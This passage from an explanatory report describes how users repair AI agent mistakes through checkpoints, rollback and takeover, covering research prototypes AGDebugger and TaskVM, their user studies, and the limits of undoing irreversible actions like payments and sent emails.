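The user can also repair a mistake by returning to an earlier checkpoint, which is called rollback. If the system saved a checkpoint after step 4 of the train booking, the user can reject the agent's choice at step 5 and return to the list of trains without repeating the search.

A checkpoint usually contains the agent's messages, plan and results so far. It may also include the address of the web page the agent was using. It doesn't contain the rail company's sales records or the friend's inbox. If the user rolls back to step 8 after the agent has finished the booking, the records no longer agree:

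| Where the record is | What it shows after the rollback |
|---|---|
| The agent's saved state | No payment and no email |
| The rail company | One ticket sold |
| The user's bank | £48 paid |
| The friend's inbox | One email with the arrival time |

The agent is now likely to pay again. *Safe to Resume* (2026), a security study of five agent frameworks, explains that a system can restore a checkpoint exactly and still leave the agent in a situation that never existed, because the outside world has changed since the checkpoint was saved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists a double payment among the failures that researchers have produced with checkpoints and rollback. LangGraph can cause similar problems because it repeats a node after a pause.

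One remedy is a separate log of irreversible actions that survives the rollback. Before paying, the system can check the log and find that it has already paid. This works only for actions that someone has identified as irreversible. Having the software block the second payment is also safer than leaving the decision to the model. When Li and colleagues gave models an organized record showing that they had already updated a customer's address, the models still repeated the update in 2 of 114 cases.

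To undo a change outside the agent's own records, the system needs an action that reverses it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that developers specify this action in advance for everything the agent may do to another system. The action would be a cancellation for a seat reservation and a refund request for a flexible ticket, but no such action exists for an email.

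Even when there is a way to undo an action, such as requesting a refund for a train ticket, it may not restore the original situation. The rail company might keep a £10 fee, or sell the seat to someone else before the user changes their mind again. The refund request can also fail, leaving the user with a second problem to repair. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running over long periods, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that undoing outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

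### AGDebugger

Rollback works best when the agent has only been gathering information. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool for this situation. It is for developers who want to find out why a team of AI agents has failed.

The researchers began by interviewing five developers at Microsoft, who said their agents often made a reasonable plan, completed the first few steps and then got stuck. To test a correction, the developers had to restart the task and wait for the agents to return to the same point. Because the models' answers varied, the original error might not happen again.

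AGDebugger saves a checkpoint before an agent processes each message. A developer can then:

1. Read through the messages to find where the work went wrong.
2. Select an earlier message and edit it, or leave it as it is to try again.
3. Restore the agents to the checkpoint saved before that message.
4. Run the work again from there, as a new branch.
5. Compare the new branch with the old one, which AGDebugger keeps.

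For the agent that uses a web browser, AGDebugger's checkpoints record the address of the page and how far the agent has scrolled. They don't save programs running inside the page or the state of the website itself. The researchers call this "good enough", since the agent will look at the page again before it continues.

Fourteen people, all of whom had worked with language models, tested AGDebugger. The agents had failed two research questions. One was how many times the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 had batted that season. The agents had exchanged 71 messages before giving the wrong answer.

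Six participants looked for the causes of the errors. They had 15 minutes for each question and spent about ten minutes reading before trying an edit. Their explanations were equally good with AGDebugger and with a simpler version that didn't let them go back, but five of the six preferred AGDebugger.

The other eight received a summary of those errors and had 30 minutes to guide the agents to the correct answer for one question. They made 24 edits, 14 of which added more specific instructions, such as telling the browser agent to sort the table by walks before reading the first row. Only two of the eight got the right answer, though the group rated the ability to go back and edit 4.9 out of 5 on average.

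Participants valued rollback, but it rarely fixed the problem in the time they had. Both successful participants edited messages near the beginning. One had the agents sort the table, and the other told them to find the answer by writing code. Edits to later messages had less effect, possibly because the many earlier messages still influenced the model. Participants also couldn't always tell whether an edit had worked, since the agents might have behaved differently on a second attempt even without the edit.

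The test was difficult because the researchers chose questions that their agents consistently failed and used models much less capable than current ones. It was easy in another respect, because looking up baseball statistics doesn't change anything outside the agents. Epperson and colleagues point out that AGDebugger couldn't take back a sent email.

### Task-state governance

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that users control the results of a task and leave the agent to revise the plan. A user booking a trip, for example, may care less about which message went wrong than about whether the train and the hotel are on the same day. The paper's prototype, TaskVM, works with agents that operate ordinary websites and apps.

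TaskVM describes a task with three kinds of information. Suppose the user asks it to move the trip from Friday to Saturday but keep a dinner reservation on Sunday:

| Kind of information | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Desired | What the agent should bring about | Train and hotel on Saturday |
| Preserve | What the agent must not change | Dinner on Sunday |
| Observed | What the apps currently show | Train on Saturday, hotel on Friday, dinner on Sunday |

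The hotel mistake appears here as a difference between the desired and observed dates. Editing the desired date sends the agent to make the change in each app, and a separate AI model then checks the result in new screenshots. TaskVM treats the task as complete only when the observed information matches the desired information and the protected items are unchanged.

This depends on someone including the hotel in the task. If the user lists only the train, nothing prompts TaskVM to check the hotel. Users therefore have to anticipate what might go wrong, although they don't have to watch every click.

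TaskVM pauses the agent at the end of its current step. If the user changes the task while the model is still choosing its next action, TaskVM discards that action when it arrives. This prevents the agent from continuing with an old date, for example, after the user has corrected it, but TaskVM can't undo a click that the agent has already made.

For rollback, TaskVM sorts the agent's actions into three groups:

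- **Reversible:** it can restore the original state completely, for example by clearing a draft.
- **Compensatable:** it can counteract the effect but not erase it, for example by sending a cancellation after a mistaken notice.
- **Irreversible:** it can't restore the original state, as with a completed payment.

Before a rollback, the user sees which actions TaskVM can repair and which it can't. This is less misleading than a single "Undo" button, especially for someone who might assume that going back will refund a ticket.

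#### The automated test

Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with two simpler agents on 36 tasks. One acted directly from screenshots, and the other wrote a plan first. All three used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. To pass, an agent had to meet every requirement, such as leaving protected information alone and stopping when told to.

| System | Tasks passed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| TaskVM | 21 of 36 | 9.2 minutes |
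| Direct agent | 18 of 36 | 4.2 minutes |
| Planning agent | 17 of 36 | 3.1 minutes |

TaskVM passed three more tasks than the direct agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and took more than twice as long. On tasks that required restoring an earlier state, TaskVM succeeded in four of six attempts. The direct agent failed all three of its attempts and the planning agent all five, but neither had a restore command. The result shows that adding a restore command helps but does not guarantee success.

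The checking model can also be wrong. It doesn't share the agent's conversation, but it is the same model and may misinterpret the same page. It also sees only the screen, so it can't confirm from a booking page showing the new date that the company has refunded the old ticket.

#### The study with 37 people

The researchers then asked 37 people to use both TaskVM and an ordinary chat interface. To make the comparison fair, they replayed recorded agent runs instead of running a live agent. Each recording included a disruption that the participant had to respond to, such as a simulated colleague changing a record.

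Participants felt more able to correct and redirect the agent with TaskVM, rating their control 5.56 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.63 for chat. They also trusted TaskVM more. Eleven people used rollback a total of 17 times in TaskVM, while two people used it four times in chat. Thirteen of the 17 uses were in tasks that didn't require it.

But by the end of the task, the same number of participants' corrections had succeeded with each interface, 18 of the 35 scored. Yang and colleagues treat this as a check that the two conditions were equally difficult, not as a measure of how well the interfaces work.

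Nobody succeeded with both interfaces, although about nine people would be expected to if success with one were unrelated to success with the other. Something in the study's design, perhaps the way it paired the tasks, may have determined who succeeded. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that people want rollback and feel better with it, but not that they repair more mistakes.

In a later session, 14 of the participants used TaskVM with a live agent on tasks they chose themselves. Two asked for automatic checkpoints at points where the agent was likely to fail. Four had problems with the agent itself, such as repeated actions and endless retries. Rollback is also hard to build reliably. In a separate set of 18 difficult tests, TaskVM's only failure was a rollback.

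### When the takeover itself fails

Research prototypes usually assume that the user can take control and give it back, but this doesn't always work in products. When users returned the browser to ChatGPT agent, it tried to continue from its earlier state. OpenAI warned that the agent might have to "re-establish the run" or ask the user again if the takeover or the return of control failed. At step 6 of the train booking, the user might then have to enter another security code. At step 9, the user would need to find out whether the payment had gone through before letting the agent try again.

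The newer cloud browser in ChatGPT Work has had problems too. Besides the frozen takeover screen, the MacStories reviewer who tried it in August 2026 found that some login panels didn't appear. After signing in on an iPhone, though, the reviewer could use the same logins from a Mac, because the browser ran on a remote computer.

One reviewer's experience of a new feature shows why an agent should stay paused until the user confirms that they have finished, though it can't show how often takeovers fail. If the agent resumed after a time limit, a frozen screen before step 9 could lead to a payment the user was trying to prevent. The stop button should also work separately from the live view, so the user can still end the task when the browser doesn't respond.

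Gemini for Mac makes a temporary copy of every file it works with, according to TechRadar's *Google Gemini can now take control of your Mac*. If Gemini ruins a spreadsheet, the user can return to an earlier version without having to understand what the agent did.

Gemini's backup copies disappear when the user starts a new task or after 24 hours, so the user has to check the results before then. Restoring a copy could also erase changes the user has made to the file since the copy was made. And because Gemini can use the web as well as files, it could email a ruined spreadsheet to a colleague, which restoring a backup on the user's Mac would not undo.

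### Matching the repair to the mistake

Environment takeover is best for a mistake the user can still correct on the screen, such as a wrong date in an unsubmitted form. Step takeover is better when the mistake affects work the agent hasn't done yet. Many mistakes need both, because the agent has already acted on the wrong information and will use it again.

| Mistake | Suitable repair |
|---|---|
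| The agent selects the wrong seat but hasn't paid | Take over the browser and change the seat |
| The agent plans to email the departure time instead of the arrival time | Edit the step |
| The agent's list of trains leaves out the cheapest one | Edit the list, or roll back and search again |
| The train is on the right day, but the plan has the old date for the hotel | Correct the plan and have the agent check later steps |
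| The agent has booked a hotel with free cancellation for the wrong night | Cancel the booking, correct the plan and book again |
| The agent has bought a nonrefundable ticket for the wrong day | None; someone has to catch it before payment |
| The agent has emailed private information to the wrong person | None; someone has to catch it before the agent sends it |

For the last two mistakes, a correction can only limit the damage. The user can ask the stranger to delete the email but can't make them forget it. Confirmations and action guards are most valuable for such mistakes, provided they show the recipient and the travel date clearly enough for the user to notice an error. Some users intervene even earlier. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, those who stopped the agent in advance did so particularly on tasks they had already had to repeat because of an error.

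An agent can also work in a way that makes later repairs easier. It can hold a hotel room with free cancellation until the user has confirmed the train. It can save the email as a draft and send it only after the payment has gone through. A flexible train ticket might cost £8 more than the £48 one, which is reasonable if the user's meeting may move again.
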